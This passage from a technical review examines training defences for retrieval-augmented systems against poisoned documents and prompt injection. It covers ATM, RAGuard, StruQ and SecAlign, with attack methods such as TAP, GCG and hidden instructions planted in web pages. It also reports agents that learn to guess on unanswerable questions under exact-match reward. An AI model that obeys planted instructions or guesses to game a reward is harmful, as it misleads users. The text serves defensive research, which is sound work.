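$D$ is the original list, $D'$ is the attacked list, and $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of the correct answer. The first sum is the usual loss on the correct answer, computed with the attacked list. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.2 by default.

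For the bridge question, suppose that with the original list the generator gives 1931 a probability of 80%, 1947 5% and a third answer 15%. With the attacked list, the probabilities are 40%, 50% and 10%. The first part of the loss is $-\log 0.4$, or 0.916. The divergence is 0.500, which adds 0.100 after weighting, for a total of 1.016.

Two features of the procedure limit what the attacker can learn. First, the score in step 2 comes from one false document read alone, but the generator later reads that document alongside genuine ones. A document that just omits the opening date can therefore score well if the generator hasn't memorized the date. Second, the score doesn't depend on whether a retriever would return the document, although a real attack works only if it does.

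### What the rounds gained

In the main test, each question came with five documents that the retriever had found in Wikipedia and five false ones. Mixtral-8×7B, a larger model related to the attacker, wrote the false documents, so the writer was different from the one used in training. Zhu and colleagues also tried other writers and an unfamiliar question set. The table gives subspan EM, the share of outputs that contain the reference answer. This is more lenient than EM, since an output such as "1931 or 1947" would count as correct if either year were the reference answer.

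| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, no fine-tuning | 33.21 | 56.52 | 38.29 |
| RAAT (7B) | 49.78 | 63.99 | 46.75 |
| RetRobust (13B) | 50.46 | 66.72 | 49.47 |
| ATM, initial tuning only | 49.73 | 66.63 | 46.75 |
| ATM, one round | 53.05 | 66.74 | 47.59 |
| ATM, two rounds | 57.73 | 69.33 | 48.91 |
| ATM, three rounds | 56.06 | 67.93 | 48.53 |

Two adversarial rounds added 8.0 points on Natural Questions, but only 2.7 on TriviaQA and 2.2 on WebQ. The initial tuning, which isn't adversarial, had already added 16.5, 10.1 and 8.5 points. A third adversarial round lowered the score on all three sets. RetRobust, which never trained on false documents, scores best on WebQ, although ATM after two rounds is well ahead there on ordinary EM (47.28% against 38.05%).

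It is hard to tell how much of the 8.0-point gain comes from training the attacker. In Zhu and colleagues' published algorithm, the generator trains on documents that the attacker wrote before its own update in the same round. The first round therefore uses a prompted but untrained attacker, and it produced a gain of 3.3 points on Natural Questions. The second round, the first to use documents from a trained attacker, added another 4.7, but the extra round of generator training could account for some of that. A fair comparison would keep the original attacker frozen for the same number of rounds, and Zhu and colleagues don't report one.

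Their test of the attacker's parts leaves the same gap, because it covers only the first round. The generator's F1 on Natural Questions was 55.73% after initial tuning and 58.90% after one full round. It was 56.68% after a round with false documents but no shuffling, and 54.39% after a round with shuffling but no false documents. False documents alone thus raised F1 by about one point, shuffling alone lowered it by more than one, and the two together raised it by about three. Zhu and colleagues suggest that shuffling makes the lists more varied. It also stops the generator from relying on a document's position, which would help it if the false documents always sat in the same place. A good part of the first round's gain therefore depends on a random step that involves no learning.

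The penalty on changed answers mattered more than one might expect. Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with different values of $\alpha$, and got these subspan EM scores on Natural Questions, starting from 49.73 each time:

| Penalty weight $\alpha$ | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.72 | 50.93 | 52.89 |
| 0.1 | 54.67 | 56.73 | 57.21 |
| 0.2 | 53.05 | 57.73 | 56.06 |
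| 0.5 | 48.81 | 47.13 | 44.37 |

Without the penalty, the adversarial rounds gained 3.2 points at best, so training on the attacker's documents accounts for less than half of the improvement. With a weight of 0.5, every round made the generator worse, and after three rounds its score was 5.4 points lower than at the start. The declines were smaller on TriviaQA (about two points) and WebQ (about one point).

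Zhu and colleagues attribute this to instability. A more specific possible explanation, which they didn't test, is that the penalty rewards agreement between two sets of answer probabilities whether or not the answers are right. If the generator is wrong with the original list, the penalty pulls it towards the same wrong answer with the attacked list. Unless the training program holds the original probabilities fixed, the generator can also reduce the penalty by becoming less certain with the original list. Both effects grow with $\alpha$.

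ATM has found some use beyond the original experiments. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) includes it in the design of an AI search system, as the method for training the generator.

### Why the rounds need not settle

Zhu and colleagues describe ATM's performance as converging within three rounds. This refers to test scores and doesn't show that the two models have reached an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing on its own. Scores can level off long before the models reach an equilibrium, or even if they never do.

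A toy example shows why taking turns isn't enough to reach an equilibrium. Suppose each model has a single adjustable number, $x$ for the generator and $y$ for the attacker, and the generator's loss is $xy$. The generator is trained to lower the loss and the attacker to raise it. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. Starting from $x = y = 1$ with a step size of 0.1, the generator lowers $x$ to 0.9, and the attacker responds by raising $y$ to 1.09. The generator keeps lowering $x$, and once $x$ is negative, the attacker starts lowering $y$. Once $y$ is negative too, the generator starts raising $x$. The pair circles the equilibrium indefinitely without converging to it. If both models update simultaneously, they spiral outwards.

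Something similar could happen with documents. Suppose an attacker succeeds with false news reports, and the generator learns to rely less on news reports. The attacker then switches to false encyclopedia entries, and the generator learns to rely less on those. By then the training data contains no false news reports, so the generator may start relying on news reports again. In every round, the generator would appear to improve against the current attacker.

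In ATM, the attacker tries to raise the generator's perplexity when it reads one document alone, while the generator tries to lower its loss on a whole list of documents, plus a penalty. Neither model minimises what the other maximises, so theorems about min-max games wouldn't apply even if the models were simple enough. Zhu and colleagues' measurements also suggest that training hadn't settled. The generator's loss on newly written false documents rose from round to round, which means the attacker was still finding more damaging ones.

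*Compete to Complete* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CARL, a method in which the retriever is the generator's adversary. The retriever supplies irrelevant documents that the generator has to tell apart from the relevant one, and the two take turns updating until, according to Liu and colleagues, they reach an approximate equilibrium. Their results don't establish this. Performance mostly levelled off around the tenth round, then slipped on three of the four datasets they tracked. They suggest that too many rounds may over-optimise the models for adversarial patterns, and they acknowledge that they haven't fully validated the method's theoretical guarantees. They tested on ordinary benchmarks without planted documents, so the results are evidence about how the training behaves, not about resistance to an attacker.

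To check directly whether training reached an equilibrium, one could freeze the finished generator and train a new attacker against it. If the new attacker finds documents that do much more damage than the old attacker's did, the earlier training had not reached an equilibrium, even if the scores had levelled off.

The same check would expose a weak attacker. If the attacker stops improving, the generator sees the same kinds of documents in every round, which amounts to training on a fixed set. If the attacker finds one effective trick and repeats it, the generator learns to resist that trick. DPO makes such repetition fairly likely because the attacker writes both documents in each pair. DPO can strengthen a habit the attacker already has, but it can't reward a kind of deception the attacker never tries.

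An example from Zhu and colleagues shows such a habit forming. The question was which character Natalie Portman played in *Star Wars* (Padmé Amidala). In the first round the attacker wrote clumsy rumours about secret extra roles. Later it learned to supply specific names, including "Padmé Amidicla". Zhu and colleagues present this as a sign of growing strength, and a specific wrong name is more misleading than a vague rumour. But a near-miss spelling may score well mainly because perplexity depends on the exact tokens of the answer. The misspelling would hardly mislead a human reader about who the character was, and learning to resist it teaches the generator something about spelling.

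### Comparing a learning attacker with a frozen one

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison missing from ATM, but for a broader kind of system. It trains an attacker together with an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by using tools such as search and calendars. The attacker writes entire tasks, including the text that the tools return. Misinformation is one of six types of attack, alongside hidden instructions and openly harmful requests, so the results are only indirect evidence about false documents.

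The agent and the attacker both started as Qwen3-8B and learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for its attempts instead of correct answers to copy. A larger model judged each attempt, giving the agent +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for completing the legitimate part of the task. The attacker received the negative of the agent's average reward. In the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the agent attempts the same task several times. The algorithm then strengthens the behaviour in attempts that scored above the group's average and weakens the behaviour in those that scored below.

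The table shows attack success rates on three public benchmarks, each of which defines success in its own way:

| Training | Agent-SafetyBench | MCP Security Bench | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.11 | 60.43 | 22.20 |
| Frozen attacker | 31.01 | 38.64 | 6.71 |
| Learning attacker | 22.91 | 32.89 | not reported |
| Learning attacker, tasks weighted | 17.84 | 31.25 | 6.18 |

The frozen attacker had already learned to write attacks from examples and kept writing new tasks, but its style of attack never changed. Training against it achieved most of the reduction on every benchmark. Letting the attacker learn helped further, but how much varied a lot by benchmark. It removed another 8.1 points on Agent-SafetyBench and 5.8 on MCP Security Bench, but on AgentDojo even the full method was only half a point better than training against the frozen attacker.

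The weighting in the last row addresses a problem that arises when the attacker is too strong. If an attack succeeds completely in all four of the agent's attempts, every attempt scores −2 and the attacker earns the highest possible reward. But GRPO compares each attempt with the group's average, so when all four scores are equal, the agent has no better attempt to learn from. If two attempts score +2 and two score −2, GRPO can strengthen the behaviour that worked. An attacker that always fails is equally uninformative, because the agent's scores are again equal. Wang and colleagues therefore gave more weight, for both models, to tasks on which the agent's rewards varied.

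They also tested attackers and agents from different stages of training against each other, using 100 starting points held out from training. The initial attacker succeeded against the untrained agent 55.81% of the time. The final attacker succeeded 92.59% of the time against the untrained agent and 49.82% of the time against the fully trained one. Training therefore nearly halved the strongest attacker's success rate, but the trained agent still failed in about half of the cases. Its benchmark scores, such as the 6.18% on AgentDojo, greatly overstate its resistance to an attacker trained against it.

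Related projects have tried to prevent other failures of co-training. *CoER* (2026), a method against hidden instructions, keeps training the defender against earlier versions of the attacker so that it doesn't lose its resistance to them. This directly addresses the cycling problem, at least for attacks that have already appeared. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which trains chat models against harmful requests, freezes one model while the other learns. It also mixes harmless requests into the defender's training, because otherwise the defender could get full reward by refusing everything.

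### Agents that search in several steps

Many systems now search, read the results, and decide what to search for next. A false document found early can change every later query, so damage can build up that a test with a fixed list of ten documents doesn't capture. Reinforcement learning suits this setting because the reward can come at the end of a series of decisions.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Context-attended Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-step Retrieval Augmented Generation*, combined reinforcement learning with a search for damaging documents. They argue that supervised training on noise prepared in advance adapts too poorly to long, complicated contexts. Their method, CARE, uses a reward model to assess whether answers are accurate. CARE makes training examples harder by altering them to lower the reward. The alterations are guided by "text gradients",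 a term that usually means written feedback from a language model on how to change a text, rather than a numerical gradient. Reinforcement learning on the altered examples then trains the answering model to raise the reward again. CARE alternates between the two steps, moving from easy examples to hard ones.

Ren and colleagues report that CARE outperformed existing methods on multi-step benchmarks under several kinds of noise. The gradual increase in difficulty should help with the problem Wang and colleagues identified, since the model can't learn from examples that are too hard at the start. One risk is that the reward model makes mistakes. A search for low rewards will tend to find correct answers that it wrongly scores low, and training on those would push the answering model away from correct answers.

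Other work on search agents has used only half of this idea, either training the agent or adapting the attacks to it. *MetaResearcher* (2026) trains a research agent by reinforcement learning in an artificial environment that contains fabricated articles, conflicting expert opinions and mostly accurate pages with a few false paragraphs. A separate set of language models writes this material, but the paper doesn't describe them as learning from the agent's failures. The falsehoods are meant to be distinguishable from the truth by careful analysis, which at least keeps the correct answer well defined. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026), the attacks evolve in response to the agent. The agent adapts too, but by updating its written knowledge about defence rather than by further training.

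Reinforcement learning without an attacker can make a search agent easier to mislead. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added paraphrased copies of a single false claim to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, left the true source in place, and counted how many of an agent's previously correct answers switched to the false one. With eight copies, 61% switched for the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Search-R1, an agent that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding exact matches with the right answer. When Yang and colleagues repeated the training on their own questions, 63–69% switched.

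The copies worked mainly by keeping agents from finding the true source. They filled the top search results, and the agents stopped searching once a passage had stated an answer. Agents adopted the false answer in 70–85% of cases when they didn't find the true source, but in only 25–34% when they did, even with eight copies in the collection. Training like ATM's, which always puts the retrieved documents and the false ones in the same list, doesn't teach a model to keep searching.

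The reward also discouraged agents from declining to answer. With exact-match reward, a wrong answer and a refusal both score zero, so guessing carries no penalty. Yang and colleagues deleted the evidence for some questions and measured how often the agent declined to answer. The rate fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 training steps.

Their own method has no learned attacker. It trains on five prepared kinds of change to the collection, each with a known correct response:

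- extra copies of the true source, which leave the answer unchanged
- copies of a false claim, which also leave it unchanged
- copies of a true claim in the same wording as the false one, so that style gives nothing away
- a rewritten source, which changes the correct answer
- a deleted source, for which the agent should decline to answer

A larger model first uses hints to produce example searches that get past the copies, and the final training examples leave those hints out. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a correct answer earns +1 if the agent found the source and less if it didn't, declining an answerable question earns 0, and a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$. If an agent that has found the source is right with probability $p$, answering earns $p - (1-p)\lambda$ on average, which is better than declining only when $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent should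 answer when it is more than 50% sure. With $\lambda = 0$, as under exact-match reward, it should always guess.

The usual form of GRPO accidentally removes this threshold because it divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. If two of eight attempts decline and six are wrong, subtracting the average and dividing gives +1.73 to each attempt that declined and −0.58 to each wrong one, whether $\lambda$ is 0.1 or 10. In one run with $\lambda = 0.1$, which should favour answering in most cases, agents declined 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Yang and colleagues dropped the division so that the size of the penalty would matter again.

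With these changes, eight copies of a false claim switched 29–31% of previously correct answers, 30 to 44 percentage points lower than for seven published agents trained with reinforcement learning. The test questions were new, but the planted copies were similar in kind to those used in training. The method also nearly quadrupled how often the agent found the true source among eight false copies, but only to 26–27%, so most searches still missed the evidence it needed.

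## Can the retriever be trained to rank poisoned documents lower?

Most of the methods so far train the generator to cope with false passages that have already reached its prompt. Training the retriever could keep those passages out and leave more of the top $k$ for genuine ones. But the false sentence "The Harwick Bridge opened to traffic in 1947" matches a question about the opening year roughly as well as the true sentence does, so the retriever needs some other sign that the passage is false.

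### Training on triplets

Many dense retrievers compare the vector of a question with the vector of a passage by cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by their lengths:

$$s(q,d) = \frac{f(q)\cdot g(d)}{\|f(q)\|\,\|g(d)\|}$$

Here $f$ encodes questions and $g$ encodes passages. The score lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the angle between the vectors, so a longer vector doesn't raise a passage's score.

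As a simplified example with two-number vectors, suppose the question about the bridge has the vector (3, 4), the gold passage has (4, 3), and a rewrite of the gold passage with the wrong year has (5, 12). The gold passage scores 24/25, or 0.960, and the rewrite scores 63/65, or 0.969, so the retriever ranks the false passage first.

A triplet consists of a question, a passage that should rank high ($d^+$) and a passage that should rank lower ($d^-$). The triplet loss is

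$$L = \max\big(0,\ s(q,d^-) - s(q,d^+) + 0.2\big)$$

where 0.2 is the margin, the lead that the gold passage should have. In the example, the loss is 0.969 − 0.960 + 0.2 = 0.209. Updates to the encoder then bring the gold passage closer to the question or push the rewrite further away. Suppose the rewrite's vector moves to (12, 5) and the other two stay where they are. The rewrite now scores 56/65, or 0.862, which puts it below the gold passage, but the lead is only 0.098 and the loss is still 0.102. Once the lead reaches 0.2, the loss is zero and this triplet has no further effect on training.

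The encoder can reach that point by memorising the link between this bridge and 1931, which doesn't help with questions about other bridges. It can also get there by learning to detect traces of rewriting, as Hong and colleagues' discriminator may have done, but this helps with new questions only if the attacker's passages have similar traces.

### A retriever trained on poisoned rewrites

In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) trained a small retriever on triplets like these. They took 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and had a language model poison the gold passage for 300 of them, using each of three methods on 100 passages. Fabrication adds false statements to the passage, contradiction reverses key facts, and reasoning poison inserts misleading steps into an argument. The passage to be ranked lower was a poisoned rewrite of the gold one in 30% of the training triplets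 and a random clean passage in the rest. They also trained a comparison retriever with the same settings on clean triplets only.

The rewrites were prepared before training began, and training included no search for passages that the current retriever ranked too high. This is training on a fixed set of bad documents by the definition used for the generator methods, although Kumar and colleagues call it adversarial training.

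In the tests, poisoned passages made up between 5% and 30% of the data. The retriever returned five passages and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answer. An attack counted as successful if a poisoned passage ranked above the gold passage and also misled the generator. The attack success rate covers only questions with a poisoned passage among the retrieved candidates, which were as few as 33. Recall@5 is the share of all 1,000 questions for which the gold passage was in the top five. The numbers of successful attacks, in brackets, follow from the published rates:

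| Poison | Questions counted | Attack success, clean training | Attack success, poison training | Recall@5, clean training | Recall@5, poison training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.282 | 0.301 |
| 5% | 33 | 0.061 (2) | 0.091 (3) | 0.268 | 0.323 |
| 10% | 69 | 0.101 (7) | 0.072 (5) | 0.259 | 0.319 |
| 20% | 139 | 0.029 (4) | 0.065 (9) | 0.256 | 0.327 |
| 30% | 190 | 0.053 (10) | 0.068 (13) | 0.256 | 0.318 |

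The experiment by Kumar and colleagues gives no good reason to think that training the retriever made attacks less likely to succeed. They conclude that it reduces attack success without eliminating it, but the number of successful attacks fell only at 10% poisoning, from seven to five. The number rose in the other three conditions, and the total over all four went from 23 to 30 out of 431. Each condition had a single random seed, so the differences could easily be chance in either direction.

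The improvement in recall is much larger. At 10% poisoning, the trained retriever found the gold passage for 60 more questions than the comparison retriever. But resistance to poison is unlikely to explain much of this, because recall also rose without poisoning. The trained retriever also did better on every poisoned version of the data than on the clean one, which is surprising because adding false passages to a collection can't by itself move a gold passage up the ranking. The versions may differ in some other way.

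Kumar and colleagues attribute the better recall to fine-tuning on rewrites that contain answers, which they think improved the ranking of relevant passages generally. This is plausible, because a rewrite shares most of its wording with the gold passage and so is harder to distinguish from it than a random passage is. Training on hard negatives is a standard way to improve a retriever, and Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, found that it improved both ordinary ranking and robustness. The comparison retriever had only random negatives. A fairer comparison would have given it equally hard negatives that contained no falsehoods.

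Kumar and colleagues may also have trained the retriever on some of the test questions. They computed recall over all 1,000 questions and don't describe a separate set for training. They acknowledge that the retriever may have partly memorised which passages answer its training questions.

They also tested the retriever on NFCorpus, a medical collection, with 30% poisoning. Attack success was 0.007 after poison training and 0.008 after clean training, a difference of about three questions in 2,481. Both retrievers found the gold passage for only about 2% of questions, so this is weak evidence of how well the training carries over to new subjects.

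Another limit is that the attacks were weak. The language model rewrote the passages without access to the retriever and without optimizing them to rank highly. Kumar and colleagues note that this may understate the danger from real attackers, and they leave testing against Zou and colleagues' attack to future work.

### Removing one passage at a time

RAGuard has a second layer, which filters passages after retrieval and needs no training. The generator first answers the question with all $k$ passages, and then answers it $k$ more times, leaving out a different passage each time. Each passage gets a score

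$$A_i = (1 - s_i) + \lambda \max(0, \Delta H_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between the full answer and the answer without passage $i$, and $\Delta H_i$ is the drop in the generator's uncertainty when that passage is missing. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. In the main experiments, the filter discards the passage with the highest score.

Suppose the bridge question comes with the gold passage, the ferry passage and the false one, and the generator answers 1947. Leaving out the ferry passage changes nothing, so its score is zero. Leaving out the false passage changes the answer to 1931. If the similarity between those two answers is 0.7 and uncertainty drops by 0.4, the false passage scores 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The filter discards it and the system answers 1931.

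With this filter, Kumar and colleagues observed no successful attacks at 10% or 30% poisoning, whichever retriever they used. This is far better than retriever training achieved, though zero successes in 69 or 190 questions is not a guarantee. They didn't test the filter at 5% or 20%.

The filter can also remove good evidence. If the generator had resisted the false passage and answered 1931, leaving out the gold passage would have changed the answer, so the gold passage could have received the highest score. The uncertainty term is supposed to prevent this, because removing a poisoned passage should make the generator more certain. But when two passages conflict, removing either one can make it more certain. Kumar and colleagues haven't yet measured how much each term contributes. At 30% poisoning, the filter lowered the trained retriever's recall from 0.318 to 0.274, so 44 questions lost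 their gold passage.

They identify agreement between poisoned passages as the main weakness. If two poisoned passages give 1947, removing one leaves the other to support the same answer, so neither stands out. Their main experiments put at most one poisoned passage in the top five, whereas Zou and colleagues' attacker typically plants five per question. Repeating the procedure after each removal might expose such groups one member at a time, but they haven't reported results for this either.

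This defence needs $k+1$ generator calls per question, or six when $k$ is five. Running them in parallel saves time on a local model, but a company that pays per call still pays for all six. Other recent defences avoid both the extra calls and the retraining. *GuardRAG* (2026) filters passages after retrieval, *ProGRank* (2026) reranks them using signals from the retriever, and *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) splits documents into fragments or masks parts of them.

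### The cost to ordinary ranking

Researchers studied adversarial training for search before applying it to planted documents. Much of this work concerns rankers, which improve the order of results from a first search. In *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested rankers on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages. The attack replaced words in a low-ranked passage with synonyms to raise its rank.

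The table shows their results for a ranker based on BERT, a 2018 language model. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, so it is 1 if a relevant passage always comes first. Here, a query counts as zero if no relevant passage is in the top ten. Attack success is the share of altered passages that rose in the ranking, whether or not they would have affected an answer.

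| Training | MRR, clean | MRR, attacked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92.1% |
| Random synonyms added | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63.2% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55.1% |
| Perturbation-invariant training | 0.389 | 0.373 | 36.1% |

Ordinary adversarial training raised MRR under attack by 0.023 and lowered it on clean lists by 0.009. If $p$ is the share of lists that are attacked, average MRR rises when $0.023p > 0.009(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above about 28%. Below that share, average MRR falls slightly, though a search system's owner might accept the loss if the attacks were especially harmful.

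Adversarial training cut attack success by 37 percentage points, of which random synonyms account for 29. The search for harmful changes added the other 8, so most of the improvement came from varied data, as with RAAT.

Perturbation-invariant training did better than standard training on clean lists as well as attacked ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues start from a decomposition of the ranker's error under attack:

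$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of passages that the ranker misplaces without any attack. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it places correctly but that some allowed substitution would move across a ranking boundary. The boundary error is provably at most the share of passages whose rank some allowed substitution would change, and that share can be estimated without knowing the correct ranking. The training loss therefore combines the usual ranking loss with an equally weighted penalty on differences between the ranker's order for a clean list and for an attacked one. This penalty resembles ATM's penalty on changed answers. It also lets the ranker learn from passages without relevance labels, which may partly explain why its clean ranking improved.

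Even so, more than a third of the altered passages rose in the ranking. Training and testing used the same type of attack, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues leave other attacks to future work.

Their aim also conflicts with RAGuard's. A ranker trained against synonym swaps learns to ignore small edits, but a retriever that resists poisoning has to react to an edit as small as changing 1931 to 1947. Training against synonym swaps could therefore make a false rewrite even harder to separate from its gold passage. Neither group tested for this.

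Some forms of adversarial training don't seem to make ordinary ranking worse. In 2023, researchers trained BERT-based retrievers with Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step method, which for text shifts the numerical vectors that represent the words. The training improved ranking on familiar and unfamiliar data and on queries with typos. However, these are natural variations rather than poisoned documents, and a shifted vector may not correspond to any text an attacker could write.

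Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, suggest instead training a retriever with actual adversarial documents as negatives. Their documents are nonsensical, but a retriever still scores them highly. Each takes less than two minutes to produce, which the researchers argue is fast enough to make such training possible. They ran only limited experiments on this and present it as a promising direction for future work.

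The 2025 study by Liu, de Rijke and colleagues compared training methods for dense retrievers with the total amount of data held constant. Adversarial training gave the best robustness, which they measured as an average over unfamiliar collections and synonym attacks, but it did poorly on ordinary ranking. Standard training had the worst robustness. To get a better balance, they adjusted the weight $\omega$ between the two aims at every step:

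$$L = \omega L_{\text{rob}} + (1-\omega) L_{\text{ord}}$$

When the ratio of the ordinary loss $L_{\text{ord}}$ to the robustness loss $L_{\text{rob}}$ is above its target, $\omega$ falls and ordinary ranking gets more weight. The target comes from earlier training runs that showed which combinations of robustness and ranking quality were achievable. Adjusting $\omega$ this way brought the retriever close to the best of those combinations without a larger model or more data.

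Using a larger model and more training data can also improve both robustness and ordinary ranking, but it takes far more resources. Robustness depended more on the amount of training data, and ordinary ranking more on model size. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues estimated that improving both by 10% over a leading 7-billion-parameter retriever would take a model with 175 billion parameters and ten times the training data. They extrapolated this from retrievers with fewer than 100 million parameters, so the estimate is for a model about 2,000 times larger than any they tested.

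## Can training make a model ignore instructions hidden in retrieved text?

A web page can give the right opening year for the Harwick Bridge and also contain a hidden instruction for AI systems to recommend a particular tour operator. If the retriever ranked this page lower, the system would lose good evidence. The generator has to use the year and ignore the instruction, so it can't just accept or reject the whole page.

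Training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text is in one respect easier than training it to resist false facts. Nothing in the sentence "The Harwick Bridge opened in 1947" shows that it is false. But whether a model should obey an instruction depends on its source, which the system that assembles the prompt can usually identify. The correct response to train on is therefore clear, whereas it sometimes isn't when documents conflict.

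Training a model to ignore instructions hidden in retrieved text is difficult because the model processes the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens and has learned to follow instructions wherever they appear. It must also still handle instruction-like text correctly, for instance when a user asks it to translate a recipe. Even a model that ignores every hidden command can still rely on a false date on the same page.

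### Marking the untrusted text

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to an old trick for making free phone calls. Early telephone networks sent control signals over the same channel as the caller's voice, so a caller could imitate a signal by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into the handset. Separating the two channels solved the problem. StruQ likewise separates the prompt into an instruction part and a data part. In a retrieval-augmented system, the retrieved passages would go in the data part.

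A program marks the start of each part of the input with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of them from the data, so an attacker can't forge the exact boundary. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to ignore instructions in the data. Half of the training examples are ordinary instructions with correct answers. In a quarter, the data also includes an instruction taken from another example. In the last quarter, the text added to the data imitates a finished answer followed by a new request. The target is always the answer to the original instruction, and the loss is the usual $-\log p(y_w\mid x)$, where $x$ is the full input and $y_w$ is the desired answer.

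StruQ separates instructions from data less strictly than telephone networks separated control signals from calls. Once those signals had their own channel, no sound a caller made could act as one. In StruQ, an attacker can't forge the tokens that mark the boundary, but only training keeps the model from following instructions in the data.

Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on two 2023 models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, with 208 requests. The injected instruction was to print a certain word, and an attack succeeded if the model printed it. The best hand-written attacks succeeded 96% of the time against the original models and at most 2% of the time after training. The hand-written attacks included some that Chen and colleagues designed against their own defence, using near-copies of the boundary markers.

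Attacks that search for effective wording succeeded much more often. In tree of attacks with pruning (TAP), another language model writes and revises the injected text. TAP's success rate fell from 97% to 9% on Llama, but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to choose tokens, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. GCG requires access to the model's weights, which many attackers don't have.

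The training examples may explain part of this weakness. Their injected instructions were random, so they usually had nothing to do with the user's request. But 68% of TAP's attacks on the trained models were closely related to the request. An attacker who plants a page to match certain questions can also write instructions related to those questions.

Training had little effect on the quality of answers in ordinary use. GPT-4 rated Llama's answers better than a reference model's 67.2% of the time before training and 67.6% after. For Mistral, the share fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

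### Training on a good answer and a bad one

StruQ's loss rewards the desired answer but doesn't penalise the answer to the injected instruction. For an image classifier with ten labels, this would hardly matter, because raising the probability of the right label lowers the others. A language model can write so many different texts that making one more likely has little effect on any other. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that this is why earlier fine-tuning was fragile, and they train on both answers. One of their examples, slightly shortened, is:

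| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Trusted instruction | Write a Python function for the task |
| Untrusted data | Determine whether a number is prime. Do dinosaurs exist? |
| Preferred answer | A function that tests for primes |
| Rejected answer | No, dinosaurs are extinct |

This training data doesn't require anyone to write attacks or judge answers, because both instructions come from an existing training set and the rejected answer is the correct answer to the hidden instruction.

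SecAlign trains the defended model with direct preference optimisation, the method ATM used for its attacker. In short form, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_w - r_l)\big)$$

Here $r_w$ is the change in the log probability of the preferred answer since this training began, $r_l$ is the same change for the rejected answer, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.693. If an update leaves the probability of the prime-number function unchanged and lowers the log probability of the dinosaur answer by 10, the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(1)$, or 0.313. StruQ's loss wouldn't change. In an experiment with Llama-7B, the average log probability of the rejected answers fell to about −140 with StruQ and as low as −300 with SecAlign.

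The table shows success rates for the strongest of three search-based attacks, with the same kind of goal as in the StruQ tests:

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

None of the hand-written attacks succeeded against the two models trained with SecAlign, and the quality of their answers, as scored by GPT-4, did not fall. Two other SecAlign models lost 2.2 and 3.2 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

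These attacks placed the injected instruction at the end of the data, as in training. Chen and colleagues also used SEP, a benchmark with about 9,100 different injected tasks. With SecAlign, attacks on the Llama3 model succeeded 6.5% of the time at the end of the data and 11.0% at the beginning. Without a defence, the rates were 64.0% and 54.7%. StruQ's rates were lower, at 0.1% and 2.1%, but it had damaged the model, and a model that responds poorly to every instruction will also respond poorly to the attacker's. In comparisons with the undefended model's answers, where 50% would mean equal quality, StruQ's answers scored 18.9% and SecAlign's scored 46.6%.

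SecAlign trains on random injected instructions prepared in advance, as in the simplest methods for bad passages, so it involves no inner maximisation. Chen and colleagues considered running GCG during training, but it takes over half an hour per example, and they estimated that even a small dataset would need thousands of GPU hours. Training Llama-7B with SecAlign took about eight GPU hours.

### A shortcut that disabled agents

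The first tests of how useful a model remained after SecAlign training gave it one instruction at a time. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, applied the method to the larger Llama-3.3-70B and tested it as an agent. On AgentDojo, whose tasks involve tools such as email and files, the model completed 59.8% of tasks before this training and 6.2% after it, even without any attack.

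A model trained with injections only at the end of the data learned to ignore the last instruction in the input, whoever gave it. An agent's prompt often starts with the system builder's instructions and ends with the user's request, so such a model can ignore the user. In one example, a user asked the agent to read a file of notices from a landlord and adjust the rent payment, and the model returned an empty answer.

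Meta-SecAlign makes two changes. It places about half of the injected instructions at the beginning of the data, so in the earlier example the question about dinosaurs would sometimes come before the programming task. It also replaces the training set's old answers, written by a weaker model, with answers that the model itself generates before training. Its response to the clean input becomes the preferred answer, and its response to the injected instruction alone becomes the rejected one.

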